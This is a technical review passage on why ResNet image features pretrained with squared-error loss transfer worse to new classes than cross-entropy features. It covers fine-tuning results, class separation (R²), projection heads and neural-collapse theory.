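Squared error does worse than cross-entropy on every dataset, and the gap tends to widen as the overlap with ImageNet shrinks. On Pets, where 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes, the gap is 7 points, although the error rate still nearly doubles, from 8.0% to 15.3%. On Cars, which shares no classes with ImageNet, the gap is 45 points. The Flowers result counts against attributing the small gaps to high accuracy on easy datasets, because cross-entropy reaches 94% there and squared error still trails by about 48 points.

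The other seven losses fall between the two, with averages from about 74.5% for sigmoid cross-entropy to about 66% for cosine softmax. These two losses share the highest ImageNet accuracy, 77.9%, so accuracy on the training task is a poor predictor of how well the features transfer. Squared error is an outlier, about 17 points below the next worst loss.

### Checks on the result

Differences in the overall scale of the features are unlikely to have put any one loss at a disadvantage. Scale could matter because the linear classifier penalizes large weights, but the candidate penalty strengths spanned eleven orders of magnitude.

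The nearest-neighbour test supports the same conclusion, and multiplying all the features by a constant cannot affect its results. Cross-entropy averages about 64% on this test and squared error about 39%. On Food-101 they score 60.9% and 27.7%, and on Cars 28.9% and 9.1%. Switching to a linear classifier, which can amplify faint differences between images, does not narrow the gap. It adds about 12 points to the cross-entropy average and about 10 to the squared-error average. If the squared-error features held the same information as the cross-entropy features in a fainter form, the linear classifier should have closed much of the gap.

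The length of training does not explain the gap either. Kornblith and colleagues measured linear transfer every six epochs during one pretraining run per loss. Cross-entropy was ahead throughout on most datasets, and the squared-error results fell below the plotted range on every dataset except Pets.

The experimenters then repeated the comparison with Inception v3, an image network built differently from ResNet-50, using three random starts per loss. Average linear transfer was 77.0% for cross-entropy and 51.6% for squared error. This time squared error was also behind on ImageNet, at 77.7% against 78.6%, possibly because they kept the settings chosen for ResNet-50. That 0.9-point gap is still far too small to explain the 25-point gap on the new tasks.

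The most demanding test was to detect five conditions, such as fluid around the lungs, in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, which look very different from ImageNet photographs. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a random image with the condition than to a random image without it. Guessing gives 50%. The official validation set has only 234 images, so the more reliable figures come from 22,431 images that Kornblith and colleagues set aside from the training data. On those images, the average AUC over the five conditions was 74.0% with cross-entropy features and 65.2% with squared-error features. Fixed ImageNet features are a poor choice for X-rays in any case, but the result shows that the disadvantage of squared error extends beyond everyday photographs.

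### Fine-tuning closes most of the gap

Kornblith and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on each new task. Average accuracy was 86.2% for networks pretrained with cross-entropy and 85.6% for those pretrained with squared error.

| Dataset | Fixed: cross-entropy | Fixed: squared error | Fine-tuned: cross-entropy | Fine-tuned: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 60.3 | 15.3 | 91.3 | 91.4 |
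| Food-101 | 74.6 | 39.8 | 88.2 | 87.8 |
| Birdsnap | 55.4 | 21.8 | 76.2 | 75.7 |
| SUN397 | 62.0 | 39.9 | 63.4 | 61.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 94.0 | about 46 | 96.7 | 95.2 |
| Average of all eight | 76 | 48 | 86.2 | 85.6 |

On Cars, squared error goes from 45 points behind cross-entropy to 0.1 points ahead. The two losses are within half a point of each other on six of the eight datasets. Most of the remaining average gap comes from SUN397 and Flowers, where squared error is still 2.4 and 1.5 points behind.

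The squared-error networks had evidently kept, or could recover, the information needed to tell car models apart. Kornblith and colleagues explain this by the finding that the choice of loss mainly alters the last few layers, which fine-tuning changes greatly anyway.

Someone who plans to fine-tune therefore has little reason to worry about the pretraining loss. But there is a strong reason to avoid squared error, at least in the form tested here, if the features will be computed once, stored, and used for image search or to train many classifiers that need little compute. Cases in between are less clear. The experimenters tried 72 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each loss and dataset. A user who tries fewer might see more of the original gap, but the study did not test this.

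### New classes and new images of the same classes

The other result that limits the finding comes from test sets that keep the ImageNet classes but use kinds of images the network was not trained on. The network is tested exactly as trained, with its original final layer rather than a new classifier.

| Test set | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 65.0 | 65.3 |
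| ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers find hard) | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 21.8 | 22.4 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 36.8 | 36.3 |
| ImageNet-C (noise, blur and other damage; error score) | 75.9 | 74.6 |

The first four rows give accuracy in percent, and in the last row a lower score is better. Squared error does slightly better than cross-entropy on four of the five test sets and slightly worse on ImageNet-R. Its lead on ImageNet-A may be partly due to how that dataset was built. It contains photographs that a standard ResNet-50 had misclassified, which probably handicaps any ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy. Most of the other seven losses also did a little better than cross-entropy on these test sets, so the small advantage is not particular to squared error. Overall, the two losses seem to perform about equally well.

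The two kinds of test require different features, though people often describe both as measuring how well a network generalizes beyond its training data. ImageNet has one class for hummingbirds, while Birdsnap has nine hummingbird species. A network that gives every hummingbird almost the same features can still label a sketch or a blurred photograph of one correctly, and ignoring the details that vary from bird to bird may even help. But those features would give a new classifier almost no information for telling the species apart. The same applies to cars, which ImageNet sorts into broad types such as sports car and Stanford Cars sorts by make, model and year.

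A shifted test with the same classes therefore checks whether the network can still make the distinctions that the ImageNet labels required under worse conditions, while a transfer test on new classes checks whether it also keeps distinctions those labels didn't require. Squared error does well on the shifted tests and badly on new classes, which fits how its deficit grows as the overlap with ImageNet shrinks. The procedures also differ, because linear transfer replaces the final layer and the shifted tests keep it. That difference alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since squared error comes much closer to cross-entropy on Pets and CIFAR-10, which also use a new final layer.

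### One setting of squared error

With eight runs per loss, the standard errors on ImageNet accuracy are below 0.1 points, and chance differences between random starts cannot explain a 28-point gap. But all eight squared-error networks use the same k and M, which the experimenters chose for ImageNet accuracy alone.

The choice may matter, because when Kornblith and colleagues varied the temperature for cosine softmax, the value that gave the best ImageNet accuracy did not give the most transferable features. They did not run a similar experiment for squared error. A smaller target M might, for instance, lower accuracy slightly on ImageNet but raise it a lot on Cars. The study shows that squared error transfers badly when tuned in the usual way, but it does not establish that this would hold under other tuning.

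The paper acknowledges that its networks and dataset are also of moderate size by current standards. It suggests that larger datasets with more detailed labels might reduce the problem, because the labels would require finer distinctions and more of the new tasks would share classes with the training data. On this view, the loss and the coarse labels together cause the damage.

The study reports expected calibration error for every loss except squared error. For cross-entropy, the error is 7.3%, falling to 2.7% after temperature scaling. This is the most thorough comparison of how the two losses affect transfer, but without a calibration figure for squared error, it cannot show whether a squared-error network that transfers badly is also badly calibrated.

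### Later comparisons

Three later papers compare the features that the two losses produce, and all three find that squared error produces worse ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, pretrained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-100 and then trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 71.2% with cross-entropy and 54.0% with squared error. The two datasets contain the same kind of small photograph but different classes, so the 17-point gap probably has more to do with the change in classes than with image style. Li and colleagues warn that their small-scale results may not hold in general, and they give only one figure per loss, without showing how much it varies between runs.

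Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, tested the features without training a classifier. For each of four datasets (flowers, aerial photographs of land use, pets and cars), they grouped images with similar features into clusters, labelled each cluster with its most common class, and counted the images whose class matched the label. Among the nine sets of ImageNet networks from the earlier study, those trained with squared error gave the worst clusters, followed by those trained with cosine softmax.

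This result is a new measurement of the same networks, so it is not an independent replication. Nguyen and Kornblith also trained new ResNet-50 networks on two smaller sets of ImageNet photographs, with 17 and 13 broad classes. For squared error, they lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001. Squared error again gave worse clusters on all four outside datasets. This is better evidence that the weakness does not depend on one training set-up.

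The losses ranked differently in clustering than in linear transfer, however. Cross-entropy was not the best of the nine, and several losses, including sigmoid cross-entropy and dropout, could give better clusters, especially on Pets. Whether plain cross-entropy beats its own variants therefore depends on how one measures the features, but squared error came last on every measure.

The most recent comparison is by Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*. They trained VGG17, a convolutional network of an older design, on 100 of the ImageNet classes, with k = 15 and M = 60 for squared error. Linear classifiers on the fixed features then had an average error of 41.9% with cross-entropy and 59.6% with squared error over eight datasets. Squared error was worse on all eight:

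| Dataset (linear transfer error, %) | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Flowers | 25.1 | 66.3 |
| FGVC-Aircraft (aircraft models) | 67.8 | 88.3 |
| NINCO (objects outside the ImageNet classes) | 24.3 | 40.7 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 63.7 | 78.9 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 21.6 | 36.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.2 | 60.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 71.5 | 83.2 |
| STL-10 (everyday objects and animals) | 13.6 | 22.4 |

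Both studies use ImageNet-R, but in different tests. Kornblith and colleagues tested networks that had already learned all its classes, and the losses performed similarly. Here, at least half of its 200 classes were new to the network, the final classifier was also new, and squared error fell 12 points behind.

On the original 100 classes, the complete networks had error rates of 12.6% with cross-entropy and 14.0% with squared error. For transfer, Harun and colleagues used the features from just before two extra layers that they had added in front of the final classifier. At that point, the error on the original classes was slightly lower with squared error (14.7%) than with cross-entropy (15.5%), so squared error's poor transfer did not come from generally weaker features.

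The comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. The extra layers had fixed weights, and both networks were trained with an additional term that spreads the features apart. Harun and colleagues developed this system mainly with cross-entropy, and they report that squared error was sensitive to its settings, so better tuning might have helped it. They also used label smoothing with cross-entropy, which probably narrowed the gap, since label smoothing lowered average transfer by nearly 2 points in the ImageNet study.

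No transfer comparison from 2026 appears to include squared error, and the existing comparisons all use convolutional networks. Harun and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, but only with cross-entropy. None of the three later papers fine-tuned whole networks pretrained with each loss, so only the original study supports the finding that fine-tuning nearly removes the gap.

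## How the loss changes the last layers: class separation

Kornblith and colleagues traced the effect of the loss to the last few layers by comparing the insides of their networks, layer by layer.

### Where the networks differ

Two networks are awkward to compare because their individual units do not correspond. Unit 7 may respond to fur in one network and to wheels in another, even if both have learned much the same things. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) gets round this by comparing how two layers relate images to one another. For n images, record the activations of a layer and compute an n × n table with one entry per pair of images, which is high when the layer responds to both in a similar way. Then do the same for a layer of the other network. If X and Y are the two sets of activations and cov(X) and cov(Y) are the tables,

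CKA = [sum over all pairs of images of cov(X) × cov(Y)] / (‖cov(X)‖ · ‖cov(Y)‖)

where ‖cov(X)‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 when the tables are identical up to a constant factor. Rotating the features, or multiplying them all by the same number, does not change it.

Kornblith and colleagues took two networks for each of the nine losses and computed CKA between all their blocks of layers, using the ImageNet validation images. Through most of the network, matching blocks were highly similar whatever the loss. Consistent differences appeared only from about the 13th of ResNet-50's 16 blocks onwards, which the paper describes as the last third of the network. Inception v3 showed the same pattern.

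They also found that fine-tuning cross-entropy networks changed the later layers more than the earlier ones, although the amount of change varied greatly between datasets. Fine-tuning therefore mostly changes the layers that depend on the training loss and reuses the earlier layers, which are similar across losses.

ResNet-50 uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero. The share of non-zero activations is also much the same for every loss in the first three of the network's four stages, but in the 2,048 penultimate features it is 92.8% under cross-entropy and less than 25% under squared error.

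Sparsity alone cannot explain why features trained with squared error transfer so badly, although sparse features may carry less detail for a new task. Cosine softmax and logit normalization also leave fewer than 25% of activations non-zero, and their features transfer far better.

### Measuring class separation

Kornblith and colleagues found a better predictor in how tightly each class clusters. They define class separation as

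R² = 1 − d_within / d_total

Both terms are averages of the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. d_within averages over pairs of training images from the same class, and d_total averages over pairs from the whole training set. R² is 0 if images of the same class are as far apart as any other images, and 1 if all images of a class have features pointing in the same direction and the classes differ.

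R² can also be read as a share of variance. For two vectors scaled to length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 minus twice their cosine, so average cosine distances are proportional to variances. With equally large classes, R² is the variance between class averages divided by the total variance of the scaled features. The total is the sum of the variance within classes and the variance between them, so

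within-class variance / between-class variance = 1/R² − 1

With cross-entropy, R² is 0.349, so the ratio of within-class to between-class spread is 1/0.349 − 1 = 1.87. Images of the same class therefore differ from one another more than the class averages do. With squared error, R² is 0.845 and the ratio is 1/0.845 − 1 = 0.18, about a tenth as large.

| Loss | R² | Within-class / between-class variance |
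|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.349 | 1.87 |
| Label smoothing | 0.420 | 1.38 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 0.427 | 1.34 |
| Dropout | 0.461 | 1.17 |
| Logit normalization | 0.517 | 0.93 |
| Extra penalty on final weights | 0.572 | 0.75 |
| Logit penalty | 0.601 | 0.66 |
| Cosine softmax | 0.641 | 0.56 |
| Squared error | 0.845 | 0.18 |

The difference between cross-entropy and squared error does not depend on the choice of distance. With ordinary Euclidean distance, class separation is 0.337 for cross-entropy and 0.842 for squared error. With Inception v3, the values are 0.356 and 0.838.

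The differences in class separation between losses arise early in training and their order changes little afterwards, so longer training under squared error does not explain them either. But under cross-entropy, separation on the training images peaks at epoch 32 and then falls, while under the other losses it levels off or keeps rising.

Accuracy can rise with almost no increase in class separation. When Kornblith and colleagues added AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen image distortions, to cross-entropy training, ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.7%, while class separation (R²) rose only from 0.349 to 0.353.

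### How a tight cluster can hide coat colour

A small example shows why class separation might matter for a new task. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs, and someone wants to use its features to tell dark coats from light ones. The first feature is −1 for cats and +1 for dogs. The second is +s for dark coats and −s for light ones. If each species has equal numbers of both colours, the between-class variance is 1 and the within-class variance is s². The measured ratio of within-class to between-class variance is 1.87 for cross-entropy, which gives s = 1.37, and 0.18 for squared error, which gives s = 0.43.

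A linear classifier can read the colour from the second feature in both cases, because shrinking s does not by itself remove that information. At s = 0.43, the classifier only needs a weight 3.2 times as large to produce the same scores. Without noise or a penalty on large weights, it classifies every animal correctly for any s above zero.

Now add a strong penalty and a small training set in which colour and species happen to go together: four dark dogs, four light cats, one dark cat and one light dog. With labels of +1 for dark and −1 for light, a heavily penalized logistic regression gives each feature a weight roughly proportional to the average of feature times label. For the species feature, eight animals contribute +1 and two contribute −1, so the average is 0.6. For the colour feature, the average is s. A dark cat has the features (−1, s), so its score is proportional to

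−0.6 + s²

With s² = 1.87 this is 1.27, and the classifier correctly labels the cat dark. With s² = 0.18 it is −0.42, and the classifier labels the cat light. The classifier now in effect detects dogs, so it mislabels every dark cat and every light dog, even though the features still contain their colour.

A weaker penalty would fix this. Kornblith and colleagues tried a wide range of penalties, so the penalty alone should not have hurt squared error much in their experiments.

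If the second feature also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.5, for reasons unrelated to colour, the best possible accuracy is 99.7% at s = 1.37 but only 80% at s = 0.43. A larger weight cannot recover the difference, because it amplifies the noise as much as the colour signal. Accuracy falls because the noise stays the same size while the colour signal shrinks, and it would not change if both shrank by the same factor.

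A fainter colour signal can also require more labelled examples. *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (Xue, Gan and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard result for linear classifiers that leave the widest possible margin between two classes. The number of examples needed grows with the squared ratio of feature size to margin. In the noiseless example, this squared ratio is (1 + s²)/s², which is 1.5 for the cross-entropy value of s² and 6.5 for the squared-error value. By this measure, learning colour from the tighter squared-error clusters takes about four times as many labelled animals.

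*How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why training could shrink the colour signal, for a two-layer network after one step of gradient descent on squared error. The learned part of the network's features depends on an input only through the input's overlap with the directions that separate the training classes. Two inputs with the same overlap therefore get the same learned features, and only the random initial weights still distinguish them. New classes end up far apart if they fall on opposite sides of the boundary between two training classes, and close together if they fall on the same side. A dark cat and a light cat both fall on the cat side, so training on species could leave them close together. The theory does not cover cross-entropy, so it does not explain why squared error would shrink the colour signal more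 than cross-entropy would.

### Changing the separation within one loss

The nine losses differ in more than class separation, so Kornblith and colleagues ran a more controlled test that used only cosine softmax and varied its temperature τ. This loss divides the cosine between features and class weights by τ, then adds an offset. Here τ applies during training, unlike in temperature scaling.

A higher temperature τ forces features closer to the weights of their class. A cosine is never more than 1, so a high τ keeps the logits close together. Suppose 999 wrong classes all have the same cosine and the offsets are equal. To give the correct class a probability of 0.9, its cosine must exceed theirs by 0.09 at τ = 0.01, but by 0.73 at τ = 0.08. At the lower temperature, the features of a class can remain quite spread out and its images can still receive confident predictions.

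| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy | R² | Cars | Pets | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9 | 0.236 | 62.9 | 91.7 | 76.0 |
| 0.02 | 77.0 | 0.358 | 58.5 | 92.2 | 74.9 |
| 0.03 | 77.5 | 0.475 | 51.8 | 92.3 | 72.5 |
| 0.04 | 77.6 | 0.562 | 45.1 | 91.7 | 69.7 |
| 0.05 | 77.6 | 0.634 | 38.6 | 91.0 | 67.0 |
| 0.06 | 77.5 | 0.693 | 33.3 | 91.0 | 64.2 |
| 0.07 | 77.5 | 0.738 | 29.1 | 90.2 | 61.6 |
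| 0.08 | 77.6 | 0.770 | 25.7 | 89.3 | 58.9 |

The last three columns give linear transfer accuracy in percent. As the temperature τ rises from 0.01 to 0.08, R² climbs from 0.236 to 0.770 and accuracy on Stanford Cars falls from 62.9% to 25.7%. From τ = 0.04 upwards, ImageNet accuracy stays at 77.5% or 77.6%, while average transfer accuracy drops by almost 11 points. These networks also share the same loss and architecture, so neither ImageNet accuracy nor a peculiarity of squared error can explain the drop.

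This is the strongest evidence that tighter classes transfer worse, but the experimenters changed the temperature τ and not the separation itself, and temperature also affects the size of the gradients. Training was unstable at temperatures below 0.05, so they multiplied the loss by τ to limit its effect on the gradients. The pattern at 0.05 and above was the same without that correction.

*Unpacking Softmax* (2025) reports similar results with other architectures and datasets. It examines the size of the logits at the start of training, which depends on the softmax temperature. Smaller initial logits led to more compressed features and worse generalization to data unlike the training set. They also lowered the rank of the logits, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary.

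### The same features do better on the original classes

Kornblith and colleagues also tested whether features with greater class separation are worse in general. They replaced each network's final layer with a new one, trained it to recognize the same 1,000 ImageNet classes using only 40,000 validation images (about 40 per class), and tested it on the other 10,000. Cross-entropy features did worst, and features with greater class separation did substantially better. The gap in accuracy between the original and retrained final layers also narrowed as separation increased.

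They interpret highly separated features as overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training images. If all Siamese cats have nearly the same features, a few examples are enough to locate the class again.

Slightly greater class separation consistently helped on only one of the eight transfer datasets, Oxford-IIIT Pets, most of whose breeds are also ImageNet classes. Label smoothing reached 92.9% accuracy there, compared with 92.0% for cross-entropy, and cosine softmax did best at τ = 0.03. Accuracy fell at very high separation, to 89.3% for cosine softmax at τ = 0.08 and 84.7% for squared error, perhaps because 12 of the 37 breeds have no ImageNet class of their own.

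### Whether squared error fits the trend

Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average linear transfer is −0.93. A rank correlation compares only the order of the losses, so the extreme values for squared error cannot inflate it much. Without squared error, the correlation is still about −0.90. But nine losses is a small sample, and six of them are variants of softmax cross-entropy, so the results are not independent.

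Whether squared error fits the trend depends on the shape one assumes. A straight line fitted to the other eight losses (R² = 0.845) predicts an average transfer accuracy of about 62% for squared error. The actual figure is 48%, so squared error is a clear outlier under a linear fit.

The temperature experiment suggests, however, that transfer accuracy falls faster as class separation (R²) increases. Between τ = 0.01 and τ = 0.02, R² rose by 0.12 and average transfer accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Between τ = 0.06 and τ = 0.08, R² rose by 0.08 and transfer accuracy fell by 5.3 points. If it kept falling at the later rate, it would average about 54% at the class separation produced by squared error. Class separation would then account for most of the 28-point gap between the two losses, leaving about 5 or 6 points unexplained. The exact split is uncertain because this estimate extrapolates beyond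 the range tested.

R² also does not measure how the class averages are arranged. Under cross-entropy, some pairs of classes are much closer in direction than others, and the cosines between class averages have a standard deviation of 0.119. Cosine softmax reduces this to 0.045 and squared error to 0.011, so all pairs of classes are almost equally far apart, as in neural collapse. If the features no longer reflect that a leopard is more like a jaguar than a lorry, they may lack information that would be useful for a new task. Kornblith and colleagues did not test this separately.

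### A projection head as a remedy

If the damage is confined to the last layers, one remedy is to train with a projection head, a small network between the penultimate features and the final classifier, and discard it afterwards. The layers nearest the loss then belong to the head, and the features that people reuse come from earlier layers.

In *Revisiting the Transferability of Supervised Pretraining*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021) pretrained ResNet-50 with cross-entropy on 652 ImageNet classes, mostly living things, and tested the fixed features on the other 348, which are man-made objects. After 100 epochs of pretraining, adding a projection head raised accuracy on the new classes from 55.9% to 63.1%. After 300 epochs, accuracy had fallen to 54.4% without the head and risen to 64.1% with it.

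The timing of this fall fits the class-separation account. Without a head, the ratio of between-class to within-class spread grew throughout training, while accuracy on the new classes rose at first and then fell after about 210 epochs. In a separate test with networks pretrained on all of ImageNet, a head raised average linear transfer accuracy over 12 datasets from 75.9% to 81.7%.

Xue and colleagues explain part of the benefit with a simple model of two linear layers, the second of which is the head. Under certain conditions on training, both layers scale each feature by the same factor, so the head's output weights the feature by the square of that factor. If the output gives species a weight of 1 and colour a weight of 0.09, the features before the head give them weights of 1 and 0.3, which makes colour much less faint relative to species. They derived this for contrastive learning,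 which trains a network without labels to give altered copies of an image similar features. They also extend the analysis to supervised learning, where earlier layers can learn distinctions within a class that are missing from the final layer.

In practice, the non-linear parts of the head seem to matter more. Wang and colleagues found that a single linear layer raised accuracy on the new classes only from 55.9% to 56.6%. Batch normalization (which rescales each feature across a batch of images) followed by a ReLU raised it to 60.5% with only about 4,000 extra parameters, and the full head raised it to 62.5%. The linear model therefore probably captures only a small part of what happens in a real network.

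A larger head has a cost. Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2022), in *No Reason for No Supervision*, trained ResNet-50 with cosine softmax and varied the number of hidden layers in the head. They tested transfer on 13 datasets and averaged the results on a log-odds scale, where higher is better:

| Hidden layers in the head | ImageNet accuracy | Transfer (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| No head | 79.7 | 0.25 |
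| 1 | 79.8 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 78.6 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 77.5 | 1.33 |

One hidden layer produced most of the improvement in transfer without lowering ImageNet accuracy. The third hidden layer barely improved transfer and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.1 points. Sariyildiz and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

The head also increased the distance between ImageNet images of the same class and made the features much less sparse. On the transfer datasets, Sariyildiz and colleagues found no strong link between within-class distance and accuracy, but less sparse features did transfer better. This suggests that sparsity, or something that accompanies it, may also matter. The findings do not directly contradict those of Kornblith and colleagues, who measured separation on the pretraining classes.

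Recent work on projection heads has focused on training without labels. *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2026) cites several studies in which discarding the whole head gave the best results on new tasks. One explanation is that the head becomes too specialized in ignoring the alterations applied to each image during training. *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025) includes a small supervised experiment with cross-entropy on CIFAR-100. Two ways of restricting the information passing through the head raised the accuracy of the features before it from 71.9% to 72.7% and 72.9%. That test used the original classes, so it provides little evidence about transfer to new ones.

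The only one of these studies to combine a projection head with squared error is the VGG17 comparison by Harun and colleagues. Their head, the two fixed layers before the final classifier, serves to keep the tight clustering out of the encoder, the part of the network that they reuse. The table gives the average linear transfer error on eight datasets, measured after and before the head:

| Loss | Error after the head (%) | Error before the head (%) | Within-class spread before the head |
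|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 66.4 | 41.9 | 2.18 |
| Squared error | 70.9 | 59.6 | 2.27 |

Taking the features from before the projection head lowered the error by 25 points with cross-entropy but only 11 with squared error. The projection head therefore did not remove the disadvantage of squared error in this experiment.

The last column is harder to explain by class separation alone. It measures the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, so a higher value means looser clusters. By this measure, the squared-error features were no more tightly clustered than the cross-entropy features, yet their transfer error was 18 points higher. The training term that spreads the features apart may have loosened the clusters without restoring useful detail. The measure does not distinguish useful variation within a class, such as the colour of a cat's coat, from noise.

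## Why both losses pull a class together: neural collapse

The tight clusters in the squared-error networks resemble an arrangement that Papyan, Han and Donoho first described under cross-entropy. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training* (2020), they kept training classifiers that already labelled every training image correctly. As the loss fell further towards zero, the penultimate features and the last layer became steadily more symmetric, a change they named neural collapse.

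### The four properties

For each class c, let μ_c be the average of the penultimate features over its training images, measured from the average over all classes. Let w_c be the row of last-layer weights for that class. Neural collapse has four parts:

- **Variability collapse.** The features of each training image converge on the average of its class. The spread within classes shrinks to zero relative to the spread between class averages.
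- **Simplex arrangement.** The vectors μ_c become equally long, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them becomes −1/(K − 1).
- **Self-duality.** Each w_c points in the same direction as μ_c.
- **Nearest-centre decisions.** The network picks the class whose average is closest to the image's features.

The second property is that the class averages have the geometry of the simplex codes. With 1,000 classes, the cosine between any two averages is −0.001, so they are nearly at right angles.

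*Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss* (Han, Papyan and Donoho, 2022) reports a search for the same pattern under squared error on raw outputs. The researchers trained three types of image network on five ten-class datasets and found all four properties, though two networks showed some outlying behaviour on STL-10. They left out CIFAR-100 and ImageNet because squared error needs rescaling on those datasets.

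### Why the same label leads to the same features

Most of the theory uses the unconstrained features model, a simplification that Mixon, Parshall and Pi introduced in 2020. It ignores the layers that compute the features and lets the optimizer adjust each training image's feature vector x directly, along with W and b. The justification is that a very large network can produce almost any features for its training images.

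In this model, variability collapse has a short proof. Hold the last layer fixed and add a small penalty on the length of the features. The part of the objective that depends on one image is then

loss(Wx + b, label) + (λ/2) · ‖x‖²

Cross-entropy and squared error are both convex functions of the logits, meaning that they never curve downwards. The logits are a linear function of the feature vector x, so both losses are also convex in x. The penalty curves strictly upwards in every direction, so the sum of the penalty and either loss has exactly one lowest point. Two images of the same class have the same label, so they share the same objective and the same best feature vector, however different they look.

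For squared error (with a factor of ½ in place of 1/K) the best features are

x = (WᵀW + λI)⁻¹ Wᵀ(t − b)

where t is the target vector and I is the identity matrix. For cross-entropy they satisfy x = Wᵀ(t − p)/λ, where p holds the softmax probabilities that x itself produces. Neither equation contains anything about the photograph except its label.

In an example with one feature, two classes and λ = 0.1, each loss puts every image of the class at a single point. The point is x = 1/1.1, or about 0.91, for the squared error ½(x − 1)², and about 1.63 for the cross-entropy log(1 + e^(−x)).

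Rescaled squared error is also convex in the logits, so the proof covers it. The proof does not cover the Brier loss, which is not convex in the logits because it flattens out when the network is confidently wrong.

### The best arrangement under squared error

The short proof holds for any fixed last layer, so it does not explain why the class averages form a simplex. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss*, let W, b and the features all vary, with a separate penalty on each, and assume that all classes are the same size. Unless the penalties on the weights and features are so strong that setting both to zero is best, every global minimum has variability collapse and self-duality.

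The simplex requires two more conditions. There must be at least K − 1 features, since K equally spaced vectors do not fit into fewer dimensions, and the penalty on b must be small. Without b, the class averages are at right angles to one another, but they still form a simplex once the overall average is subtracted. With too few features, the best solution only approximates the simplex, and the averages differ in length. Zhou and colleagues saw the effect in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. With fewer than nine features, squared error fitted the training images less well and did worse on test images, while cross-entropy performed about the same however many features there were.

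Zhou and colleagues prove that, with more features than classes, every stationary point of the objective that isn't a global minimum is a strict saddle, a point from which some direction leads downhill. Methods such as SGD almost always escape these points. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, three optimizers all brought ResNet-18 close to collapse, but the trained networks differed notably in test performance.

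### The route to collapse

Han and colleagues study how features change during training. Squared error makes this tractable because the best last layer for any set of features has an exact formula, the least-squares solution. They split the loss into the part that would remain with this best last layer and the extra loss that arises because the actual layer differs from it. In their networks the second part became negligible from an early epoch, so they analyse an idealized "central path", on which the last layer is always the least-squares solution for the current features.

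On this path, only the separation of the classes relative to the spread within them matters. Han and colleagues describe it with K − 1 numbers ω, each giving the separation along one direction in units of within-class spread. Under their version of gradient descent, every ω follows the equation

c₁ log ω + c₂ω² + c₃ω⁴ = a + t

where t is training time, the three constants c are positive and shared by all directions, and a depends on the starting value. For large t the fourth-power term dominates, so every ω grows like the fourth root of t. The separation thus becomes infinitely large compared with the spread, which is variability collapse. The ratio between the largest and smallest ω also tends to 1, so no pair of classes stays closer together than any other, and the averages form a simplex.

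The growth is slow. The ratio of within-class to between-class variance falls like 1/ω², or 1/√t, so halving it takes four times as much training. The result depends on strong assumptions: no weight decay, infinitely small steps, and features that are continually rescaled to keep their within-class spread constant.

Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2023), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, remove the rescaling and still prove that the relative within-class spread falls steadily along the central path. With regularization, it falls exponentially. They also note that in practical networks the spread stops falling above zero, at a level that depends on the data, the architecture and the settings. One reason is that the last few layers cannot freely rearrange features if the earlier layers have left the classes far from collapsed.

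### The same optimum under cross-entropy

Cross-entropy leads to the same arrangement. According to Zhou and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues proved in 2021 that every global minimum is fully collapsed and every other stationary point is a strict saddle, provided that weights and features are penalized and there are at least as many features as classes. With cross-entropy, the simplex appears for any strength of the penalties and does not depend on b.

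Without penalties, cross-entropy has no finite minimum. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse*, show that the features and weights grow without limit once the total loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. Their directions approach stationary solutions of the problem of separating all the classes by a fixed margin with the smallest possible features and weights. The margin is the gap between the correct logit and the largest other logit. The best solution to this problem is neural collapse, and the other stationary solutions are again saddles.

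The weak point of all these proofs is that they treat the features as free variables. A real network computes the features of every image with the same weights, so changing the features of one image changes those of others. Weight decay also penalizes the weights, not the features. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) address this in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* by analysing whole networks trained on actual data. They prove that under either loss, the global minima of sufficiently deep residual networks and transformers are approximately collapsed, and that the approximation improves with depth.

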